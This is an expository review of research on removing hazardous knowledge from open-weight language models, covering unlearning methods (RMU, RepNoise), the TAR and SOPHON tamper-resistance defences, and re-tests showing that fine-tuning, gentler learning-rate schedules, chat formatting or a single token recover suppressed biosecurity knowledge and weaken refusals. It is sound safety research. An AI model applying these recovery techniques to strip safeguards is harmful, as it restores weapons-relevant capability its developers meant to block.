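The first of them was *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, published by Hu, Fu and colleagues in June 2024. In one experiment, they made a model forget the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned it on passages from the books that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". After the fine-tuning, it again answered "Hermione Granger". This kind of recovery succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often when it had been heavier.

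They then tested relearning on WMDP, using general public information related to some of its questions, and checked that none of it answered the questions directly. To make the test harder, they removed the answer options and had GPT-4 grade the written answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 before unlearning. Three unlearning methods, each applied in a low-compute form that trains few weights, cut the score to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning raised it to between 5.1 and 5.2. The low-compute form was more fragile, but unlearning with all the weights gave similar results, with relearning raising one model's score from 1.27 to 6.2.

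A toy experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests how this can happen. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", made it forget the lists, and then retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". If the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, the model went back to writing "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test, although the retraining text never contained "Mark". It did so in 23% of tests if the pair had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made each name less probable but left the link between them intact. The relevance of the retraining text also mattered. A list of women's names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and gibberish did so in 9%.

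Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B released by its developers. They compared it with two models they had trained themselves, one with another unlearning method, negative preference optimisation, and one to refuse questions on the same subjects. They fine-tuned each of the three on ten harmless examples. The untreated model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions.

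| Treatment of Zephyr-7B | Score before fine-tuning | Score after ten harmless examples | Share of the lost score recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

On this test, RMU was less durable than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered completely. Łucki and colleagues call the ten examples unrelated to the removed knowledge, which is slightly inaccurate because the examples came from the retain set, which covers neighbouring subjects such as general biology. Hu and colleagues had found that related text works better.

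Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, largely removed that doubt in November by fine-tuning on ordinary web text. They used two models and two unlearning methods, RMU and one based on gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly. In one experiment they tried to remove all of biology, and in another the knowledge that WMDP covers. RMU had cut Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biology questions from 66.3% to 14.6%, and fine-tuning raised it back to 65.7%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct recovered just as fully. These scores were measured after 1,000 training steps, but 100 were usually enough to restore the biology knowledge, and so little general web text could hardly have taught a model expert virology.

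The 14.6% score is well below the 25% expected from guessing because the RMU model often gave no valid answer. When it did choose an option, it was right 39% of the time. Part of the recovery was therefore just the model answering questions again. Doshi and Stickland think that unlearning mostly teaches a model to filter out harmful questions.

### Hidden or deleted

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this suspicion into a definition. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has really removed the answer, then the weights afterwards should look the same as they would have if the other year had been correct. Formally, with $Y$ the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure, removal requires

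$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they approximated it. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events, and trained a model to forget them all. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Any of the remaining facts that the model recovered must still have been in its weights.

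Deeb and Roger tested a form of gradient ascent, training on wrong answers, and RMU. They divided each retrained model's accuracy on the unseen facts by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, this recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. The rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because a model that had lost everything would still guess 25% correctly. If the original model scored 60%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42%, and a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, roughly four fifths of the way from guessing to full recovery. Deeb and Roger also used RMU to unlearn the historical dates so aggressively that the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the dates.

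The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. Two of the three methods, but not RMU, brought the recovery rate for these below 35%, compared with at least 25% from guessing alone. So unlearning can come close to deleting knowledge that a model picked up late and shallowly. Researchers who test their methods on invented facts will tend to overestimate how well those methods work, because hazardous knowledge mostly comes from pretraining.

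These experiments also undermine the earlier evidence for deletion. Deeb and Roger point out that attackers can extract knowledge from RMU models even when probes fail to find it, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Rosati and colleagues had relied partly on probes, which detected less about harmfulness in RepNoise models than in ordinary ones. When Deeb and Roger retrained a RepNoise model supplied by its developers, they had to search through more hyperparameters than usual, but eventually reached the same accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists RepNoise among defences that eliminate harmful representations, which was its aim, but the retraining result suggests that it does not remove them.

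A low WMDP score also doesn't show that knowledge has been deleted. In Łucki and colleagues' test, refusal training, which is not thought to remove knowledge, lowered Zephyr-7B's score to 27.9%, below its score with either unlearning method. Researchers still use WMDP scores to compare unlearning methods. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a new method beats RMU by scoring lower on WMDP and slightly higher on general knowledge, but neither score measures what fine-tuning would bring back.

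However, Hu and colleagues found it easy to restore an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but could not get it to complete sentences with the forgotten content. The other three studies also tested RMU with multiple-choice questions. None of the four showed that fine-tuning restores an RMU model's ability to write explanations, which a person seeking help with a weapon would need.

Multiple-choice scores can also recover for reasons unrelated to hazardous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* found that guessing from the answer options alone scores about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. If RMU also disables the ability to guess this way, a rise from 30% to 50% might reflect only the return of that ability. Only the part of the score above 50%, which was 12 to 16 points in these tests, is hard to explain by guessing.

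Other evidence still supports the view that unlearning suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. Deeb and Roger's models also recovered the years of obscure events, which a model can't guess from a list of options. For gradient-based unlearning, Hu and colleagues showed that written answers return as well. For RMU, it is still unclear how much usable knowledge an attack with few resources recovers. The failure to restore sentences in RMU models is weak reassurance, since it shows only that one kind of attack didn't work.

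A durable safeguard also doesn't have to delete the hidden knowledge, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, so long as recovering it takes enough effort. RMU fails as a safeguard for open weights because ten harmless examples were enough to undo most of its effect on the test. RepNoise did better by this standard, since attackers had to use different data or search for the right settings, but neither takes much effort.

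### When forgetting is irreversible

Researchers later examined whether any unlearning is permanent. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) call forgetting catastrophic if the model also loses knowledge it was meant to keep, and reversible if brief fine-tuning restores the forgotten material. The goal is forgetting that is neither catastrophic nor reversible.

The researchers applied six unlearning methods to two models of 6 and 7 billion parameters, trying to remove knowledge of scientific abstracts, computer code and mathematics instead of weapons knowledge. A single round of unlearning usually produced mild, reversible forgetting. One form of gradient ascent, for example, lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, and relearning raised it back to about 77%. The models were retrained on the forget set, so some of the recovery may be new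 learning. But their internal representations had stayed largely intact, and small changes near the output had been enough to lower the scores.

Repeated rounds of unlearning did more damage. Some models collapsed on everything but recovered after relearning. Clever prompts and worked examples could not restore their performance, so a developer who tested only with prompts would have thought the knowledge was gone. Other models never recovered, but they were useless because they had also lost the knowledge they were meant to keep.

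Xu and colleagues found one case that seemed both targeted and irreversible, an outcome they describe as exceptionally hard to achieve. "Irreversible" has a limited meaning here because they allowed no more relearning text than there was text to forget, and an attacker who has downloaded the weights can train for longer.

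## Tampering Attack Resistance, August 2024

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in August 2024, exposes a model to fine-tuning attacks while building the defence, which RMU and RepNoise do not. It repeatedly attacks a copy of the model, measures how well the attack worked, and changes the original so that the same attack would work less well. In its developers' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average attack recovered much less biosecurity knowledge from the TAR model than from one treated with RMU. But the TAR model lost much of its general knowledge, and the most successful attack recovered nearly everything the safeguard was meant to block.

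### Meta-learning in reverse

TAR borrows from meta-learning, which usually aims to make models learn faster. The best-known technique, model-agnostic meta-learning, has two nested loops. The inner loop briefly trains a copy of the model on some task, and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the next round of inner training goes better. Chelsea Finn, who introduced this technique in 2017 with two colleagues, also co-wrote *Self-Destructing Models* with Henderson and others. In that paper, the outer loop instead adjusts the starting weights so that the inner training goes worse.

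The algorithm is called meta-learned adversarial censoring. Each outer step adjusts the original weights to raise the attacker's error on the harmful task and lower the model's error on the permitted one. The algorithm also tunes the simulated attacker's learning rate and output layer to make the attacker as strong as possible. Ideally, further training from the resulting weights easily improves performance on the permitted task but gets stuck on the harmful one.

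Raising the attacker's error was an unreliable goal. The blocked task had only two possible answers, so a model could maximize the error by always giving the wrong one, and an attacker could then recover the right answers by swapping the labels. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker rescale or reverse the model's outputs before they measured its error, which improved the blocking slightly.

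*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, April 2024) applied simulated fine-tuning to image models. In the main experiment, the researchers took a classifier trained on one set of photographs and tried to stop it from learning another set with ten categories. Fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model on the new photographs gave an accuracy of 84.8%, and training a new model from scratch gave 62.7%. The protected model reached at most 15.2%, when random guessing would give 10%, and its accuracy on the original photographs fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%. An attacker would have done better to train a new model, which is the ideal that Henderson and colleagues had set. However, the defenders and the simulated attacker drew their data from two halves of the same collection, which favours the defence.

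Deng and colleagues also worked out why raising an attacker's error makes training unstable. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Its gradient with respect to the model's raw score for answer $i$ is

$$\hat{y}_i - y_i$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability the model gives to that answer and $y_i$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The gradient is large when the model is badly wrong and small when it is nearly right. In ordinary training this is convenient, since the updates shrink as the model improves. A defender who wants the model to be wrong gets the opposite: the better the defence works, the larger the updates become, until training diverges. One of SOPHON's replacement losses pushes the model towards giving all $C$ answers the same probability. Its gradient is $\hat{y}_i - 1/C$,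 which fades to zero as the model gets there.

### The two stages of TAR

TAR starts with a safeguard that doesn't need to survive fine-tuning. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use Random Mapping, a relative of RMU. It assigns each token (a word or fragment of a word) its own random vector and pushes the activations towards it at every layer, whereas RMU uses a single random direction at one layer. On its own, Random Mapping cut Llama's score on the WMDP biosecurity questions to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks brought the score back to 61.6% on average.

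The second stage makes the safeguard harder to remove. It searches for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where

- $A_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, and $a(\theta)$ the weights after attack $a$;
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, the tamper-resistance loss, is low if the model is still safe after the attack;
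- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the model has kept its ordinary abilities. It adds the prediction error on harmless text to the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and those it had just after the initial safeguard;
- $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ set how much each term counts. For biosecurity they are 4 and 1.

To minimise the first term, the defender has to know how a small change in the released weights would alter the outcome of an attack on them. An attack shifts the weights by some amount $\delta$, which depends on where it starts, so $a(\theta) = \theta + \delta(\theta)$. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

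$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta)) = \Big(I + \frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\Big|_{a(\theta)}$$

The difficult term is $\partial\delta/\partial\theta$, which describes how the attack would change if it started from slightly different weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, it is a matrix with 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns. Methods that avoid writing it out involve working backwards through every step of the attack. TAR drops the term, computes the gradient at the attacked weights, and applies it unchanged to the original ones. SOPHON also uses this first-order approximation.

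Suppose a model had a single weight, with the value 2, and an attack moved it to 5, where the slope of the tamper-resistance loss is 4. TAR would update the original weight as if the slope there were also 4. But if starting one unit lower would have left the weight only half a unit lower after the attack, the true slope with respect to the original weight is half of 4, or 2. TAR would then move the weight in the right direction but use a slope twice as large as it should be. With billions of weights, the direction can also be wrong, so results have to justify using the approximation.

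### One outer step

For biosecurity, TAR simulates six attacks. All of them fine-tune the model on dangerous biology text, and two fine-tune it on harmless text first. Each outer step chooses one attack and sets aside a batch of dangerous text that the attack won't use. The attack then runs for 64 steps. At intervals, such as every fourth step, the program tests the partly attacked model on that batch, computes the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss and adds it to a running total. This lets one long attack also serve as a series of shorter ones, which saves a great deal of computing.

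The program then discards the attacked weights and restores the ones it started from. It computes the gradient of the retain loss on harmless text, combines it with the total from the attack, and updates the weights once. In the next outer step, it attacks this slightly hardened model.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 outer steps on eight data-centre GPUs. Each included 64 simulated attack steps, for a total of 48,000, nearly a hundred times as many as in each 500-step attack they later used to test the model. A developer would do this computation only once, but the amount would grow with the size of the model, and Tamirisa and colleagues list scaling among TAR's limitations.

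### Why entropy worked better

Henderson and colleagues had used the obvious tamper-resistance loss, which is the attacker's error with its sign reversed. Tamirisa and colleagues tried this with a cap on the error to keep training from diverging. The model learned to make the attacker's error rise sharply during the first few steps of fine-tuning, but the error then dropped and stayed low, so the defense did little to stop an attacker who could keep training.

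They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

An invented model with a four-word vocabulary shows how cross-entropy and entropy differ. If it gives 97% probability to one wrong word and 1% to each of the others, including the right one, the cross-entropy is 4.6 but the entropy is only 0.17. If it gives 25% to each word, both are 1.39, the maximum entropy for four words. Maximising entropy therefore pushes a model towards equal probabilities, whereas maximising the attacker's error rewards confident wrong answers. A model that gives such answers may still hold the information an attacker wants, like Henderson and colleagues' model with its labels swapped.

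Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the entropy of its next-token predictions can be at most about 11.76 nats. If the attacked model spreads its probability evenly across all tokens, the attacker's loss is also about 11.76, whichever token is correct. By the end of TAR's training, the simulated attacker's loss stayed high through all 64 steps.

Entropy may work better than error partly because it has an upper limit. Error has none, so one enormous value early in an attack can make the average over all steps look excellent. Average entropy can be near its limit only if entropy is near that limit at almost every step. But the version with capped error also failed, so this can't be the whole explanation, and the choice of entropy rests mainly on experiments.

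Tamirisa and colleagues present a separate loss in the outer loop as new in this setting, but SOPHON's equal-probability loss, which Deng and colleagues published four months earlier, had much the same purpose. Tamirisa and colleagues call that work concurrent. They used a different SOPHON loss when they adapted the method to Llama, and the model's general knowledge score fell to 27.2%, close to guessing. Their adaptation of Henderson and colleagues' method kept a score of 49.1%, but attacks brought its average biosecurity score to 50.6%. TAR beat both, although a comparison with the SOPHON loss most like its own would have been more informative.

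### The average attack

In the current version of the TAR paper, from February 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues report 26 attacks on the biosecurity safeguard and 24 each on the chemical and cybersecurity safeguards, with each attack lasting 500 steps. They repeated each attack three times and averaged the results. The general knowledge scores below are from before the attacks.

| | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR | WMDP score, undefended | WMDP score after attacks, RMU | WMDP score after attacks, TAR |
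|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% | 56.5% | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% |

The undefended model scores 45.5 points above guessing on biosecurity. After the attacks, the RMU model averaged 88% of that margin and the TAR model 22%. No earlier safeguard in the comparison kept the score nearly as low as TAR did. The chemical and cybersecurity results look even better, but the undefended model scores lower on these subjects, and the attackers had no unfamiliar dangerous text to train on because Tamirisa and colleagues could not find any of similar quality.

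In the biosecurity experiment, Tampering Attack Resistance lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 points, about 30% of the 42.3 points by which the score had exceeded guessing. RMU lowered it by only 1.5 points. It is hard to imagine a company releasing a model with the larger loss when competitors offer undamaged ones.

A milder version of TAR looks more attractive. With $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ at 1 instead of 4, general knowledge stayed at 62.5% and the average attack reached 39.9%. The stronger setting lowered the average attack's score by another 4.7 points but also lowered general knowledge by 7.8 points.

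Tamirisa and colleagues also tested what each stage contributes. Leaving out the initial safeguard, Random Mapping, hardly changed the score after attacks (35.5%), but the model then scored 47.3% before any attack. Random Mapping evidently keeps ordinary users from accessing the knowledge, and nearly all the resistance to fine-tuning comes from the simulated attacks.

That resistance lasted well beyond the 64 steps used in training. In one test, the attacker's error stayed at 7 or above for all 1,000 steps. An error of 7 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 1,100. An attack on a model protected by an older unlearning method succeeded in under 20 steps. The plateau in the attacker's error was longer and higher when the simulated attacks in training were longer, with 64 steps doing better than 32, 16 or 8, as Henderson and colleagues had found on a smaller scale.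 In five repeated runs, the plateau lasted about 500 steps each time, after which the results varied.

### Eight attacks that got through

The safeguard failed mainly against eight of the 26 biosecurity attacks, which raised the model's score to 43–68%. The other 18 left it at 24–30%, close to guessing, so the average was 35.2%.

| Kind of attack | Number | Biosecurity score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
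| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | 2 | 62% and 68% |
| A learning rate outside the range used in TAR's training | 2 | 60% and 61% |
| A learning rate that varies in repeated cycles | 2 | 52% and 53% |
| One unfamiliar rule for updating the weights | 2 | 43% and 44% |
| All others | 18 | 24–30% |

TAR's biosecurity safeguard failed its developers' own worst-case standard. The best attack raised the model's score to 68%, restoring about 95% of the undefended model's margin over guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varies against parameter-efficient fine-tuning and some unfamiliar learning rates. They also write that scores stayed near random chance for nearly all attacks, but this was true of only 18 of the 26. The chemical and cybersecurity safeguards did better. The best attacks on them reached 38% and 36% respectively, each restoring a little over half of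 the undefended model's margin.

TAR's resistance to the eighteen failed attacks is still impressive, because it shows that the defence generalised beyond the six attacks used in training. Some of the eighteen used dangerous text that TAR had never encountered, others changed the amount of text per step, and two used only harmless text. The harmless-text attacks took the RMU model to 60% and 68% but left the TAR model at 24%.

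When TAR blocks an attack, the attacked model usually does badly on general knowledge too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because they see preserving the model's usefulness as the attacker's responsibility. But honest users could also ruin their model if their data happened to contain some of the blocked material.

To check that harmless fine-tuning still works, the researchers trained the protected model on economics. Its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But they ran this test at the same unfamiliar learning rate that let attackers raise the biosecurity score to 60% by training on dangerous text. The model may be easy to fine-tune for good purposes only under conditions that also make it easy to fine-tune for bad ones, and one experiment on economics can't settle whether this is so.

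### Refusals

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. Here the tamper-resistance loss rewards the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after a simulated attack. The testers fine-tuned the protected model on harmful conversations in five ways, then tried a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a refusal. The jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model after the same fine-tuning.

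A difference of 8.6 points would matter little to an attacker. Before any fine-tuning, the jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 31.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model, so the defence roughly doubled the risk from people who don't modify the weights. It also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues say that resistance to jailbreaks before tampering was not their priority, and they suggest combining TAR with a safeguard against them.

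Tamirisa and colleagues do not explain why refusals were harder to protect. One likely reason is that the entropy loss can make the model unable to produce a whole category of text, whereas a model that refuses must still write fluently about the same subjects. They do note that the refusal loss does not necessarily flatten the attacker's error, the effect that made the knowledge safeguard work.

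### Attacks outside the sample

Each of the eight successful biosecurity attacks updated the weights differently from all six simulated attacks. The simulated attacks all changed every weight, used the same update rule and drew on two fixed learning rates. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights, probably takes the model through combinations of weights that none of the simulated attacks reached.

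An experiment in the TAR paper comes close to measuring how much this matters. Early versions of the defence had failed against two-stage attacks that combine harmless and dangerous text. These attacks reached 58.7% when Tamirisa and colleagues left them out of the training and 29.7% when they included them. Their forecast about parameter-efficient fine-tuning is based on this patch. The average over the remaining 24 attacks also fell by about eight points. But the experiment also shows how well an attack can do when the defender hasn't anticipated it, and an eight-point reduction would not have stopped any of the eight attacks that got through.

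TAR minimises the expected loss over $A_{\text{train}}$, a set of attacks the defender specified, so a low value does not limit the loss from an attack outside that set. Results on a sample normally carry over to new cases from the same source, which is why a poll of a thousand voters can predict an election, but attackers don't choose at random from the defender's list. They see the finished weights, can try one approach after another, and keep whichever works. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, note that no existing method for making models resist harmful training offers a theoretical guarantee.

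TAR would probably improve if defenders simulated more kinds of attack. But they would have to find those attacks before releasing the model, because they can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

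## The re-tests of December 2024 and the revised claims

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues reported that RepNoise and TAR both failed when people other than their inventors attacked them. Often the attacks differed from the inventors' own only by changes so small that an attacker could make them by accident. TAR had also damaged its model far more than its inventors had measured. Two months later, Tamirisa and colleagues published a new version of their TAR paper with narrower claims.

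### Attacks within the developers' rules

The testers worked at Princeton and Google. They included Peter Henderson, who had told WIRED in August that TAR's approach seemed to hold up, and Nicholas Carlini, who had spent years breaking published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model.

The testers attacked the models that the developers had released instead of training their own copies, so a faulty reconstruction can't explain the failures. The RepNoise model was a version of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the TAR model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the biosecurity safeguard, the only one of TAR's three knowledge safeguards available for download. The testers did not try the chemical and cybersecurity safeguards, and they left out TAR's version for refusals because its developers had reported only a marginal effect.

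Qi and colleagues also kept to the developers' threat models. They used only fine-tuning, and for RepNoise they mostly stayed within the range of learning rates that its developers claimed it could withstand. Their attacks on TAR lasted 1,000 steps, the low end of the 1,000 to 5,000 that its developers then assumed. They consulted both groups of developers to check that they were running the methods correctly.

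### Running the same attack five times

Fine-tuning involves chance because training programs normally shuffle their examples, and a different order produces somewhat different weights. The RepNoise evaluation code did not shuffle them, so a given attack always produced the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published results with that code, then turned shuffling on, changed nothing else and ran each attack five times. The published scores lay within the range of the five runs. But at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful run left the protected model almost as harmful as the undefended one. RepNoise's developers had already noted this sensitivity to the random seed.

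The testers also re-tested three attacks from the TAR paper. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of them failed completely and the third partly succeeded, reaching about 45% on the WMDP biosecurity questions. This time, the best of five runs for each attack exceeded 60%. The undefended model scores about 71%, so a score of 60% restores roughly three quarters of that model's margin over guessing.

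TAR's developers had intended to shuffle the data, but a library function in their code could silently undo the shuffling or replace the chosen seed. Runs that should have differed may therefore have been identical.

How much does a defence achieve if it stops an attack only some of the time? If each run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

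If $p$, the chance that a single run removes the safeguards, were a hypothetical 20%, the chance of at least one success would be 67% after five runs and 89% after ten. The attacker would need five runs on average and could tell which one worked by asking the model a few questions. Such a defence would multiply the cost of an attack by about five, from $200 in 2023 to $1,000. That increase would hardly deter anyone serious about building a weapon.

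### Different code and slightly different settings

The attacks became stronger when the testers ran them with a widely used public training library instead of the developers' own programs. The RepNoise model became as harmful as the undefended one, and attacks on TAR succeeded more consistently. These results are more relevant because an attacker would probably use the public library.

Faults in the RepNoise code may explain part of the difference. Its simulated attacker trained the model on the questions and on padding, the filler that makes all examples in a batch the same length, as well as on harmful answers. Learning to predict filler does not help an attacker, so the published tests probably tested the defence against a weakened attack.

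Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the RepNoise test questions appeared in the data used to build and attack the defence. It is unclear whether this overlap favoured the defence or the attack, since both had trained on those questions. They therefore repeated the attack with three separate datasets and 699 new test questions. The protected model again did no better than the undefended one.

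The main text attributes the gap in harmfulness solely to the difference between the two training programs, but an appendix lists other differences, including a change in how the model generated its test answers. That change could account for some of the extra harmfulness.

One of the original attacks on TAR succeeded in some runs and failed in others. When the testers changed only how the learning rate varies during training, the attack succeeded reliably with no more computation. Tamirisa and colleagues had tested a very similar learning-rate schedule and found that the safeguard held.

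Their 28 attacks were also less varied than they appear. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of them applied ordinary fine-tuning to the same collection of biology text with different hyperparameters, while the other eight used three other collections. Even a long list like this can miss a setting very similar to one it includes.

### The same question in chat format

Qi and colleagues raised the score of TAR's first release without fine-tuning it. The usual WMDP procedure presents each question as plain text and counts whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the model's answer. The model scored about as well as guessing under this procedure. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in the chat format used for conversations with Llama 3. The model now tended to write out a reply instead of starting with a letter, so they had GPT-4o and people separately record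 which option each reply chose. The model scored above 45% by either count, even though they marked replies with no clear choice as wrong.

They also measured the format's effect with the usual letter procedure. The opening marker in the table below is a special symbol that normally begins every text the model reads.

| Format of the question | Undefended model | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
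|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Plain text with opening marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| Chat format | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| Chat format with opening marker | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

Adding a single symbol raised the first release's score from 24.0% to 39.8%. The first release's gains in chat format are more striking because the undefended model did worse in that format. A developer who tested only the plain format would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

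The second release doesn't have this weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that the retain set contained a good deal of biology text, so their training had pushed the model to forget biology and preserve it at the same time. They removed that text, retrained the model and released the new version in October 2024. According to Qi and colleagues, this correction was independent of the re-test, which had already covered the first release.

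At the developers' request, the testers used the second release for their main results, so the scores above 60% after fine-tuning come from the repaired model.

### What the general exam missed

The repair impaired the model's answers to harmless biology questions. The testers wrote 100 elementary questions with GPT-4o's help, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked by hand that none was useful for developing weapons. The second release often answered them with nonsense. When asked to define enzymes, it produced computer code and fragments of words in several alphabets.

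To put a number on this, Qi and colleagues measured how predictable the answers were to GPT-2, a small older language model. The measure is called perplexity, and for a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that GPT-2 gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 4 means that GPT-2 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The undefended model's answers had a perplexity of 3.8, the first release's 5.0 and the second release's 16.4. In other question formats, the second release's figure rose to between 45 and 92.

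The choice of forget set may help explain this. Tamirisa and colleagues built part of it by having a language model sort biology-related text into "Cellular Biology" and everything else, then using the cellular biology text. Much of what TAR trained the model to forget was therefore ordinary science. In the first release, the contaminated retain set had probably protected some of that science by accident.

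The damage extended well beyond biology. For each test below, the testers prompted the TAR models in two ways and reported the better result, which favors TAR.

| Test | Undefended model | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
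| Mixed reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 44.2% | 27.6% | 31.6% |

Tamirisa and colleagues had used the first of these tests to judge how much the knowledge safeguard harmed the model's performance. The loss of about ten points looks tolerable, but that test only requires the model to pick a letter. The mathematics, reasoning and programming tests require it to write out an answer, which the TAR models often couldn't do. On a word problem about selling duck eggs, the second release wrote a few sensible words and then gibberish.

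These results make TAR's resistance less useful. Few developers would publish a model that scores under 5% on grade-school mathematics, and few attackers would want it, since anyone could download the undamaged original.

The safeguard also weakened the model's refusals, even before any fine-tuning. The undefended model complied with 4.3% of the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues had written for their 2023 study, while the first TAR release complied with 29.9% and the second with 18.8%. On another set of 450 harmful requests, compliance rose from 22.2% to 58.3% with the first release and 32.2% with the second. The testers suggest that TAR's training may have made the model forget part of its earlier refusal training, much as harmless fine-tuning had in 2023. A company that used TAR to keep biosecurity knowledge out of reach would have made its model more likely to comply with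 other harmful requests.

### Why some attacks had failed

TAR still stopped some attacks in some runs. To find out how, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's error during training. In the less successful attacks, the error rose sharply within the first few steps. The gradients, which the training program uses to update each weight, were enormous at that point.

In its simplest form, a training step is

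$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient and $\eta_t$ the learning rate. If $g_t$ is a thousand times its usual size, the update is too, and it can throw the weights so far that the model stops working. The attacker then spends the rest of the run trying to repair a broken model. This would also explain why models that resisted an attack in TAR's own tests usually did badly on general knowledge afterwards.

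If TAR works by making the start of fine-tuning unstable, an attack that keeps its first updates small should defeat it. The testers' altered schedule kept those updates small. The spike largely disappeared, the error fell smoothly towards zero, and the biosecurity score recovered most of its range every time.

In tests by TAR's own developers, two of the eight attacks that beat the safeguard made much smaller updates throughout, which is also consistent with this.

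The last step in the explanation is less certain, and Qi and colleagues write only that they suspect it. Training programs usually rescale gradients before applying them, so a huge gradient need not produce an equally huge update. But the practical conclusion doesn't depend on this step, because the gentler attack worked whatever the mechanism was.

In a relearning test like those in the other 2024 studies, the testers fine-tuned the second TAR release only on text from the retain set. They again recovered most of the biosecurity score, both with the developers' code and with their own. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that TAR had removed the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had also tried fine-tuning on harmless text, but their attack failed. The new attack started more gently, which suggests that instability at the start of fine-tuning, rather than a lack of knowledge,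 had protected the model.

This experiment is flawed because some of the retain text may have touched on the tested subjects. That text came from the same biology-related collection as the forget text, and a language model had sorted the two. The experiment also took nearly three times as much computation as the gentler attack on the forget set. Fine-tuning the biosecurity model on biology text could also restore its scores on chemical security and cybersecurity, which is harder to explain away because biology text can't have taught it cybersecurity.

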